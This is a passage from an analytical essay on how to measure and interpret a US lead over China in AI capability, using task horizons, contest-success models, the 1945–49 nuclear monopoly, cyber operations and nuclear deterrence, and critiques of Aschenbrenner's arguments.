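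Task horizon is stated in hours, but it measures task difficulty rather than hours of human work replaced. Hours replaced would be a good unit, since saving two hours is roughly twice as good as saving one. In METR's example, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. METR also compares AI systems with people who are new to a project, on tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

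Naam estimates that AI has an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes on real work inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough, because he adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and derives the benchmark figure from index scores. If the factor of 33 applied equally to leader and follower, the ratio between them would not change, but a lead of 6 hours on the benchmark would be 11 minutes in practice. Naam also argues that horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. If he is right, a seven-month lead would also correspond to a smaller ratio on real work.

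The hours that agents spend running are no substitute for a measure of capability, because an agent can run all night and fail. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents now run for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

Dollars also qualify if they measure what the work is worth, though what people spend is easier to observe. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62 percent in a month, but the agents probably did not become 62 percent more useful in that time. An OpenAI survey came closer to measuring value by asking researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Valuing a seven-month lag would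 require asking what they would give up to keep today's agents instead of going back to those of seven months ago.

A count of tasks solved is a good unit if somebody needs the tasks done and the list doesn't run out. A percentage of a fixed list fails the second condition, as the table of scores shows. ECI points have no use by themselves and become informative only when linked to something else. For example, under the rule of five points per doubling, the 8 points for a seven-month lag correspond to a ratio of about 3.

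### Common errors

Analysts can easily use one doubling time to calculate the size of a lead and another to forecast its growth. Using 89 days to show that the United States is five times ahead, and then 196 days to forecast how the absolute difference will grow, assumes two incompatible rates of progress. Even a single doubling time can come from the wrong period. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that started from the 2019 to 2025 trend, which implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and was raised to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five.

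Progress in index points can also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At the new pace, Anthropic gains about as many points in seven months as it used to gain in 13. But this is one company's rate, and Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier. Outsiders also can't check much of the case for this speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

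Another error is to subtract index points as if they were units of output. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the ECI rose by 5.1 points and METR's estimate of the task horizon rose by 61 minutes. Between o3 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by less, 3.2 points, but the horizon rose by more, 93 minutes. An 8-point gap today therefore doesn't represent the same amount of work as an 8-point gap two years ago.

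A leader with 3.4 times a follower's task horizon may not get 3.4 times the benefit, although people also assume that value is proportional to horizon. METR fits a curve for each system that gives its chance of success at every task length. The early Mythos Preview's curve can be reconstructed from its two published horizons, 17.4 hours at 50 percent and 3.1 hours at 80 percent. If a follower has a curve of the same shape and a horizon 3.4 times shorter, the leader succeeds on 91 percent of one-hour tasks and the follower on 79 percent. The rates are 52 and 29 percent on 16-hour tasks, and 34 and 16 percent on 40-hour tasks. At every task length, the leader succeeds less than 2.7 times as often as the follower.

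A seven-month lead then means about 15 percent more completed tasks for a company whose work is mostly one-hour tasks, and about twice as many for a company that needs 40-hour projects done.

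## Choosing the measure that fits the strategic question

Governments, like companies, need different things from a lead. A government may want to get a capability first, win a direct contest, be richer and better armed than a rival, or only be safe. A constant lag affects each aim differently.

| Strategic question | What decides it | Effect of a constant lag under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
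| Who gets a capability first, and for how long alone? | Months, compared with the time needed to use the capability and the time the rival needs to respond | The same period alone with each new capability |
| Who wins a direct contest? | The ratio or the absolute difference | The leader's chance stays the same or rises |
| Who has more wealth or equipment? | Accumulated differences | The difference keeps growing |
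| Is a country past a fixed level that is enough? | Whether it has reached that level | None, once it has |

### Having a capability alone

Only the leader has a given capability until the follower matches it, so the leader's period of exclusive access lasts as long as the forward lag. In the running example, that is eight months, both for today's 16-hour system and for the 128-hour system a year from now. Exponential growth doesn't lengthen this period, although a more capable system may get more done in it.

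But a country that has a capability may not be ready to use it. Suppose the leader needs *a* months to put a new capability into service, which includes testing it, training staff and buying equipment. The follower needs *b* months to do the same once it has the capability, and the forward lag is *s*. The leader then has the capability in service alone for

s + b − a

months. If both sides need a year, the leader still gets its eight months, only later. If the leader needs 12 months and the follower needs 6, the leader gets two months. If the follower needs only 3, it puts the capability into service a month before the leader does, despite trailing by eight months in research. When adoption takes years, as Ding expects for general-purpose technologies, a difference in the speed of adoption can easily outweigh a lead of a few months in models.

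The leader also has to compare how long it will be the only one with a capability to how long its plan takes. Two months might be enough to repair the worst flaws in a country's software, but not to build a fleet. A rival can also respond without matching the capability. If the rival finds a countermeasure a month after the leader first uses a new weapon, the weapon is fully effective for only that month, even if the lag is much longer.

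### Hirshleifer's two models of a contest

In a direct contest, both sides act at the same time, and the outcome depends on how strong each is at that moment. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two formulas for the outcome, intended to cover wars, lawsuits, strikes, election campaigns and rent-seeking (competing over existing wealth instead of creating more). Side 1 commits resources C₁, side 2 commits C₂, and p₁ is side 1's probability of winning or its share of the prize.

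- Ratio model: p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)
- Difference model: p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

The parameters m and k determine how strongly an advantage in resources affects success. In both models, sides with equal resources each have a one-half chance of success. Each side's chance stays the same if both sides' resources double in the ratio model, or increase by the same amount in the difference model.

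In the running example, if each side's task horizon stands for its strength, the ratio model with m = 1 gives the leader a chance of 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8. A year later, the chance is 128 / (128 + 32), which is again 0.8. The difference model here uses k = 0.02 per hour, a value from one of the curves Hirshleifer plotted.

| Months from now | Difference (hours) | Leader's chance, ratio model | Leader's chance, difference model |
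|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 768 | 0.80 | Above 0.99 |

These numbers are only illustrative. With m = 3, the leader's chance in the ratio model would be 0.98 throughout. With k = 0.04, its chance in the difference model would rise from 0.62 to 0.98 within the first year. But whatever the parameters, a constant lag leaves the leader's chance unchanged in the ratio model and moves it towards certainty in the difference model.

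Which side is gaining can even depend on the model. Suppose again that the follower halves its lag during the year, from eight months to four, and ends at 64 hours against the leader's 128. The follower's chance rises from 0.20 to 0.33 in the ratio model but falls from 0.44 to 0.22 in the difference model.

### Which model fits

Hirshleifer expected the ratio model to fit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference model to fit where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A side that commits nothing loses everything in the ratio model if its opponent commits anything, but keeps some share in the difference model. Hirshleifer considered keeping a share realistic because completely plundering even an unresisting victim takes resources.

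He also thought that military experience favored the difference model, in which extra strength helps most when the two sides are exactly equal. An army gains most from reinforcements when they take it from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the gains generally peaked near equal forces. This evidence is modest support for the difference model, because a ratio model with a large exponent predicts nearly the same pattern. With m = 5, the gains are largest when a side has 92 percent of its opponent's strength, and battle records may not be precise enough to distinguish 92 percent from 100.

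In Frederick Lanchester's standard equations of combat, the force that is larger after adjusting for fighting effectiveness always wins. Hirshleifer points out that this is the limit of the ratio model as m goes to infinity. If a contest worked that way, only who was ahead would matter, so a lead of one week would be as good as a lead of two years.

The choice between the two models is partly a choice of scale. If we measure strength in doublings instead of hours, the difference model becomes the ratio model, with m = k / ln 2. A lead of two doublings then gives a 0.8 chance of winning when k is about 0.69 per doubling, just as a ratio of 4 does when m = 1. Contest outcomes can show which scale is right, though benchmark scores alone cannot. If a 128-hour system beats a 32-hour system as often as a 16-hour system beats a 4-hour one, the ratio model fits. If the 128-hour system wins more often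 than that, the difference in hours also matters.

The way luck affects a contest also helps show which model fits. A later survey co-written by the economist Skaperdas describes how to derive such formulas by assuming that each side's output depends on effort and random noise, and that the side with the higher output wins. If luck multiplies each side's output by a random factor, a fourfold lead is equally safe at every level, as in the ratio model. If luck adds or removes about the same amount at every level, it matters less as both sides grow, and the difference model fits better. Which of these applies to AI may depend on the kind of contest.

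Both formulas start from the resources each side commits, and a country may commit only part of what it has. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being more powerful than its opponents by every measure. He concludes that being "merely much more powerful" than China would not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. A smaller advantage could still improve its bargaining position or its chances in a war, even if it could not impose its values without unacceptable losses.

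Hirshleifer's models partly explain this, since the side with more at stake commits more. In one of his examples of the difference model, with k = 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units and gets 93 percent of the prize. The second does best to commit nothing and take the remaining 7 percent. Neither this kind of surrender nor peace can be an equilibrium in the ratio model, because when one side commits nothing, the other can take everything with the smallest effort. The choice of model therefore also affects whether we should expect a follower to keep racing.

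### Stocks and fixed levels

Wealth and equipment accumulate, so a lead in them depends on the sum of past differences. Suppose for simplicity that output is proportional to task horizon, with each hour letting a country build one drone a month, and that both sides start with 1,000 drones. Over the first year, the leader builds about 646 drones and the follower about 162. Although the leader builds four times as many, it ends the year with only 1.4 times as many drones, 1,646 against 1,162. After the second year, it has 6,817 against 2,454, or 2.8 times as many.

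Old stocks therefore hide a lead in AI at first, and the ratio between the stocks approaches 4 only slowly. But the difference in stocks outlasts the lead that produced it. If the follower caught up in AI after the first year, both sides would build at the same rate from then on, and the leader would keep its roughly 480 extra drones until they wore out or became obsolete.

Other aims require only a fixed level of capability. For example, a country that can certainly retaliate after a nuclear attack may gain little deterrence from doubling its arsenal. Past the required level, neither the ratio nor the difference matters for such an aim. This reasoning fails if the required level rises. A country that wants its networks to withstand the best attackers needs better defences whenever the attackers' AI improves, so it is competing with them.

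### What American policy aims for

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected a constant lead as the goal for some technologies. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) describes the earlier policy as a "sliding scale" under which the United States had to "stay only a couple of generations ahead". For foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He didn't set a target for AI models, although developers need such chips to train them.

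The sliding scale is a constant lag, counted in generations instead of months. If every generation improves performance by the same factor, the policy also fixes the ratio between the two countries' performance, while the absolute difference and the rival's own level keep growing. This could satisfy a government that wants to be the only one with each new generation for a while, or one that believes the absolute difference decides contests. A government that believes the ratio decides them would be less satisfied, because its chance of winning would never improve.

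"As large of a lead as possible" doesn't specify a measure, but in practice it means slowing the rival as well as speeding up at home. Suppose that controls stopped the follower at 4 hours while the leader kept doubling for a year. The lag would grow from 8 months to 20, the ratio from 4 to 32 and the difference from 12 hours to 124. The leader's chance of winning after the year would be 0.97 in the ratio model, compared with 0.80 under a constant lag, and 0.92 in the difference model, compared with 0.87. With these numbers, holding back the follower helps the leader much more if ratios decide the contest, because if differences decide it, the leader's own growth already provides most of its advantage.

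Sullivan also had the rival's absolute level in mind. He praised the controls on Russia, saying they had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. If the aim is to keep a rival below the level it needs for good weapons, the size of the American lead doesn't matter.

The main weakness of his formula is that it has no stopping point. In both of Hirshleifer's models, a side that is ahead gains less and less from each additional unit of strength. In the ratio model with m = 1, going from a ratio of 4 to 8 adds nine percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, and going from 8 to 16 adds five. At some point the next increase isn't worth the resources it takes, so a government that follows the formula still has to decide when to stop.

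The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) sets the goal of remaining the world's most technologically advanced country. That goal is about rank, so a one-month lead would satisfy it as well as a two-year lead. The White House also wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward". That depends on how many people and companies adopt them, so a country with slightly worse but cheaper models could win on this measure. The strategy rejects global domination as an American goal and aims to prevent others from achieving it, so on paper the United States isn't seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

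A more detailed document, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), followed in August 2026. It is the first White House strategy with that title since 1995, according to Willrich (2026) in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. The strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in military and other national security uses of AI and autonomy. Neither phrase translates into a number of months or a ratio.

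The document does separate some of the questions in the table. The White House says the United States will sometimes need systems that less capable countries cannot match, and at other times a direct edge over its adversaries' closest equivalents. Sole possession of a system depends on the lead in months, while an edge in a contest depends on the ratio or difference between the two sides' capabilities. The White House also wants to prevent any adversary from doing significant harm to the American homeland without first facing the American military. That aim is closer to requiring a fixed level of protection, although the level will rise as attackers improve.

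Stocks also appear in plans to combine a few sophisticated weapons with large numbers of cheap ones. The White House also warns against competing where a capable adversary can counter American moves with less effort. Sullivan's formula leaves out the possibility that a large lead in such a field might bring no advantage, because the rival can respond without catching up.

The stated reason to lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is to avoid being surprised by a breakthrough. This lead is again best measured in months, because the leader needs enough warning to prepare before others have the same system, and a system ten times better than theirs would not give it more time.

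### Are leads too short-lived to matter?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that countries should not drop safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He says doing so makes sense only if a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, if the rules slow developers down, and if reaching the frontier first adds more security than it removes. He rejects all three premises. On the first, he argues that capabilities spread so quickly that advantages are "measured in months, not decades".

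His evidence for a collapsing American lead is mixed. He cites Stanford's comparison of the best American and Chinese models. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Both tests have a maximum score, which could explain part of the narrowing. His better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The American lead there fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. These percentages depend on the rating scale's arbitrary zero point, but so steep a fall must reflect a real change in how often people preferred the American model. The estimates of four to eight months made in 2026 also support his claim that the lead is short.

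A short lead is most damaging to plans that require sole possession. If the forward lag is seven months and both sides adopt new systems equally fast, a plan that needs a year of sole use will fail. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure, dominant standards or breakthroughs in defence. So whether he is right about this type of question depends on how long each of these would take, and some of the infrastructure work might well fit into a few months.

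His argument is much weaker for direct contests. He writes that by the time a winner could use its advantage, "the field has already equalized". That is true of any one capability, but the contestants remain unequal because the leader has also improved in the meantime. Its advantage disappears only if the lag shrinks towards zero, or if progress slows so much that a few months bring little improvement.

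The gap between models is a poor measure of a country's stock of AI resources. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He uses these figures to show that greater resources have not produced a durable lead in capability. But a country with ten times the computing power can run far more copies of an equally good system, and a rival doesn't gain data centres by imitating the model.

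Abiri's argument is strongest where a fixed level of capability is enough. He warns that AI models could help people with modest resources make biological weapons. If a certain level is enough for that, followers will reach it within months of the leader. Further progress would not protect the leader unless it had used those months to build defences.

Abiri's target is also narrower than leads in general. A government deciding whether to drop a safety rule needs to know how much the extra speed would add, which is usually much less than the value of the whole lead. Suppose dropping a rule lengthened the follower's lag from seven months to eight. With a doubling time of four months, the ratio would rise from 3.4 to 4, and the leader's chance in the ratio model with m = 1 would rise from 0.77 to 0.80. In the difference model, its chance after a year would rise from 0.86 to 0.87. A rule that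 prevents serious accidents could easily be worth more than that gain. But a set of rules that erased the whole seven-month lead would reduce the leader's chance to 0.5 in either model.

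## Judging military advantage from a lead in AI models

Armed forces fight with systems they have already bought, tested and trained people to use, which are seldom the newest ones in the laboratory. A lead in models becomes a lead in war only after each side's fielding delay:

lag between forces = lag between models + follower's fielding delay − leader's fielding delay

The calculation used above for the period of sole use also gives the lag between the two forces across everything they operate. If the lag between models is seven months, and the leader takes 24 months to field a new model while the follower takes 12, the lag between forces is 7 + 12 − 24, or minus five months. The follower is therefore five months ahead in the field.

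If task horizons double every four months, the leader's forces in this example use systems with 1/64 of the horizon of the leader's newest ones. The follower's forces use systems as good as the leader's were 19 months ago, with about 1/27 of the horizon of the leader's newest. Both forces use systems far less capable than those in their own laboratories, and fielding systems a month sooner would help either side as much as gaining a month in research.

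The delay depends on what a force is fielding. Software that runs on existing computers can arrive quickly. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 requires AI vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. That is a target, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon meets it. A unit also needs time to learn what a new model is good for.

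New weapons take so long to field that a small difference in fielding speed can cancel a lead of months in AI models. In July 2026 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon intends its faster route, for rapid prototyping and fielding, to take five. If the leader needs 12 years, a follower that needs 5 percent less time makes up seven months. If the leader needs five years, the follower would need 12 percent less time to make up the same seven months. These figures cover only the United States, so we can't tell from them which country would field AI-designed weapons first.

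### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. The lag was 49 months, seven times the average lag that Epoch AI found between the United States and China in AI. Until then the Soviet Union had no bombs, so the ratio between the two arsenals was infinite. Yet the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which cut the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin in June 1948.

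One reason is that the arsenal was tiny for most of the period. The table compares the estimates in the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* with the higher year-end counts in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

| Year | American bombs (book chapter) | American bombs (NRDC) | Total yield in megatons (book chapter) |
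|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

By either count, the United States added more than half of its 1949 arsenal in the final year. NRDC's last figure includes bombs added in the four months after the Soviet test.

The United States would also have had trouble delivering the bombs it had. From 1946 to mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry them. These belonged to a single group in Roswell, New Mexico, and needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare two a day, so the 50 bombs listed for that year would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Over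 303 runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy it.

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949) estimated what an atomic offensive would achieve if it went to plan. The committee, led by Lieutenant General Harmon, assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. That was more than three times as accurate as LeMay's crews had been. The committee estimated that attacking 70 target areas in about 30 days, as planned, could kill as many as 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent.

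Even so, Harmon and colleagues did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would unite most of its people against the United States and would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East. They expected Soviet forces to weaken later, largely for lack of fuel. The committee still wanted the bombs used early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. It expected the bombs to help win the war, but thought the war would be long and other forces would have to finish it.

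The other reason was the size of the Soviet army, which had about 175 divisions. The British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster ten to meet an attack. American planners expected to lose most of continental Europe within months and then fight their way back. The monopoly on atomic bombs had to make up for much weaker conventional forces, and 50 or even 170 bombs were too few.

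The monopoly did have some effect. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that fear of nuclear war kept Stalin cautious. During the blockade, Soviet forces left the Western airlift alone, although they could have jammed its radars, and Stalin ended the blockade in 1949 without getting what he wanted in Germany. After the first Soviet test, he remarked that if it had come a year or so later, the Americans might have tried the bomb out on his country. However, there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade. The monopoly probably limited how far the Soviet Union would go in a confrontation, which is a useful advantage for the leading country but falls far short of domination.

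A longer monopoly might have ended differently. According to *Espionage During the Manhattan Project*, most experts believe that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union three to five years. Without the thefts, the monopoly would have lasted until sometime between 1952 and 1954, and by 1953 the United States had 1,169 warheads. Harmon's committee could well have reached a different conclusion about an attack with that many. The actual four-year monopoly was too short mainly because the United States spent most of it learning to mass-produce bombs.

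That makes the monopoly a good comparison for AI-designed missiles or drones, which somebody has to build, but a poor one for AI that runs as software. The owner of a trained model can copy it onto every suitable computer it has, so there is no equivalent of the years with only nine or 13 bombs.

### Why larger arsenals later added little

The American stockpile kept growing after the monopoly ended, reaching 22,229 warheads in 1961. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate, and most of the additional warheads gave the United States very little military advantage.

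Second-strike capability is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. In an interview with Rodriguez, the researcher Nikita Lalwani calls it the central pillar of deterrence, because a first strike is suicidal as long as the victim keeps this ability. Suppose a state has 500 warheads and its enemy can locate 400 of them. Whether the enemy has 2,000 warheads or 20,000, it can destroy only those 400, because extra warheads don't help it find the other 100. If 100 warheads are enough to devastate the attacker, having the tenfold larger arsenal makes no difference to the outcome.

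The same limit applies to wealth. The Bulgarian news site Fakti points out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get either country to do what it wants, largely because both have nuclear weapons. If a ratio of 1,000 in economic output does not let one nuclear power control another, the running example's ratio of 4 in task horizon probably won't either, unless AI can get around the weapons.

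### Cyber operations

Cyber operations come closest to having no fielding delay. An attacker can run a new model on computers it already owns, against software its rival already uses. The lag between forces is therefore almost the same as the lag between models, which AISI and Epoch AI put at roughly four to seven months in cybersecurity in 2026.

Whether that is long enough to be useful depends on how soon defenders fix the flaws. Suppose the leader's model finds a flaw six months before the follower's models can. The leader needs one month to turn the flaw into access to the follower's networks, and the follower needs two months to install a patch after learning of it. By the fielding formula, the leader can have access for up to 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 months.

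That is an upper limit, because the follower may learn of the flaw in other ways. An attack can reveal the flaw it used. If the leader's companies sell their best model abroad, the follower's defenders can use it to check their own software. The two countries also run many of the same browsers and operating systems, so when the leader repairs a flaw to protect its own people, the patch protects the follower too. If the leader instead keeps the flaw secret to use in attacks, it leaves its own networks exposed to the follower's models six months later.

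Access to a hacked system can also outlast the lag. Operators of old industrial equipment may take years to install a patch, and a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already created other ways back in.

With a lead of some months, a country's models may be capable of whole kinds of attack that the follower's are not, as Kimi K3's failure to manage any browser exploits in the AISI and CAISI tests suggests. But neither those tests nor the estimated lags measure how quickly a foreign ministry or a power company repairs its systems. The follower's human hackers may also manage attacks that its models cannot. It is reasonable to conclude that a prepared attacker could use such a lead for several months, but not that it could count on having that long.

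With a constant lag, the leader would keep finding new flaws as the follower caught up with the old ones, so it might always know of a few that the follower didn't. That advantage would end if defenders eventually removed nearly all the serious flaws in the software that matters. Each flaw is also usable for only a limited time. A spy can still benefit from temporary access, but a military needs access on the day of the attack and must keep replacing any it loses until then.

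### Aschenbrenner's case for a short lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a short lead in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, could be decisive. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

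He then argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead was. If AI improves itself very rapidly, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because systems could go from roughly human-level to far better in that time.

The arithmetic supports the upper part of his range. If a century of progress takes a decade, progress is ten times as fast as before, and a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace. A one-year lead is worth only ten, so it would match the Gulf War gap only if progress were 20 to 30 times as fast. A lead of seven months, China's average lag in AI, is worth about six years at ten times the old pace. It would match the Gulf War gap only if progress were 34 to 51 times as fast.

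The comparison has other weaknesses. The 20 to 30 years were a lag between forces whose technology was already in the field, while Aschenbrenner is discussing a lag between AI systems. The 100-hour ground war came after more than five weeks of bombing, and one war isn't enough to separate the effect of technology from that of training or command. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The coalition aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, so even this victory falls short of the domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

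Aschenbrenner does address fielding, since he expects robots to build the weapons and the economy to grow by tens of percent a year. But at 30 percent a year, a seven-month lead gives only about 17 percent more output. Growth at that rate gives the leader overwhelming quantities of equipment only if its lead lasts for years.

### The reply from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum

Aschenbrenner's strongest claims are about militaries that have no superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the actual rival would have AI only slightly worse than the leader's. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. People who favor a race tend to assume that some level beats even the one just before it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue it is at least as plausible that no single step is decisive, and that dominating a rival takes a larger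 gap, such as level 30 against level 15. In that case, an AI that could defeat every army that exists today might still fail against a rival one level behind.

They don't define a level, and the two numbers are only an example. But if we count each doubling of task horizon as a level, a gap of 15 levels means the leader's task horizon is more than 30,000 times the follower's. With a doubling time of four months, the follower would be five years behind. A follower seven months behind trails by less than two levels. For a seven-month lag to equal 15 levels, task horizons would have to double every two weeks.

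Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have shown that a small gap need not be decisive, but not that it won't be. They support the stronger claim by citing Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a country has, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI can supply them. This account fits the nuclear monopoly well but fits cyber operations badly, since they need hardly any new equipment.

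Rivals can also prevent a large gap from opening, for example by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined operations of a powerful state. A follower that stole the leader's newest model could cut its lag to almost nothing, provided it had the skill and computers to run it. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is this poor and expects China to steal what it needs unless the laboratories improve their security. The United States would therefore first have to protect the short but decisive lead he describes.

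The rival's other option is to attack. A state that expected to lose its independence within months would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An advantage that took two years to build would give the rival two years to attack. Very fast progress would leave less time, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case it would not dominate any other country.

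### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Much of this disagreement depends on whether nuclear deterrence lasts. Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed alongside Lalwani by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that as long as it does, even very large economic and military advantages from AI will not necessarily let one nuclear power dominate another. If AI undermined deterrence, the leader could become unrivalled. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces from inside its borders, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

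At present a disarming first strike is nearly impossible. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives as reasons that an attacker doesn't know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are, and that its missiles are not precise and fast enough. To escape retaliation, an attacker could destroy the weapons before their owner fires them, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It can also combine these. If the victim has N warheads, the attacker destroys a share d of them on the ground and its defences stop a share i of the rest, the number that arrive is on average

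N × (1 − d) × (1 − i).

If a country has 500 warheads, a first strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 25, and missile defences that stop 95 percent of those let 1.25 through. Either measure alone would have to be 99.75 percent effective to achieve the same result. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes this point in words, arguing that missile defences only have to stop what survives the first strike, not a full attack. So AI could endanger deterrence through several partial improvements, without making any one weapon perfect.

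But an average of 1.25 arriving warheads is still a terrible risk. If each warhead's fate is independent, there is a 71 percent chance that at least one arrives. Both shares would have to reach 99 percent to bring that down to 5 percent. The fates are not independent, though, because one undetected submarine can carry dozens of warheads. The attacker also could never rehearse against the real target, so it would be risking its cities on an untested estimate.

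Tracking mobile launchers looks like one of the easier parts of the task. Another forum post, *AI and ISR*, cites research suggesting that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where the launchers are likely to operate. AI would help sort the images, but someone would still have to build and launch the satellites, and build and deploy undersea sensors and interceptors. Each has its own deployment delay, and a rival would see much of the construction. It could respond with more submarines or with weapons that avoid missile defences altogether. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the examples of torpedoes aimed at coasts, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled into the target country in advance.

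A lead of a few months could plausibly matter in an attack on command networks, because such an attack could rely mostly on software. But the attacker would have to cut every important link at the same moment and be sure that it had succeeded. The victim can also prepare by authorising some commanders to fire if they lose contact.

The lead needed to defeat retaliation is therefore hard to state in months or as a ratio. The leader has to reach a fixed threshold, the ability to stop nearly every warhead, and use that ability before the rival adapts. Matching the leader's AI would not by itself make the rival safe, because being able to destroy the leader's weapons doesn't protect the rival's own. The rival needs a countermeasure, which it might develop well before or well after it catches up in AI. A seven-month lead could be enough if the decisive step were a cyberattack that worked the first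 time. If the step required new satellites, sensors and interceptors, the leader would probably need to stay ahead for years, and the rival would have reason to strike before those systems were ready.

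## What keeps a lag constant, and how fast a follower could catch up

Two countries that developed AI separately would have no reason to stay the same number of months apart. The follower's lag would keep growing if its research were slower than the leader's, and the follower would eventually take the lead if its research were faster. Yet Epoch AI estimates that China has stayed between four and 14 months behind the United States since 2023. One explanation is that the follower learns from the leader, and learns faster when it is further behind.

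### Why a lag can hold steady

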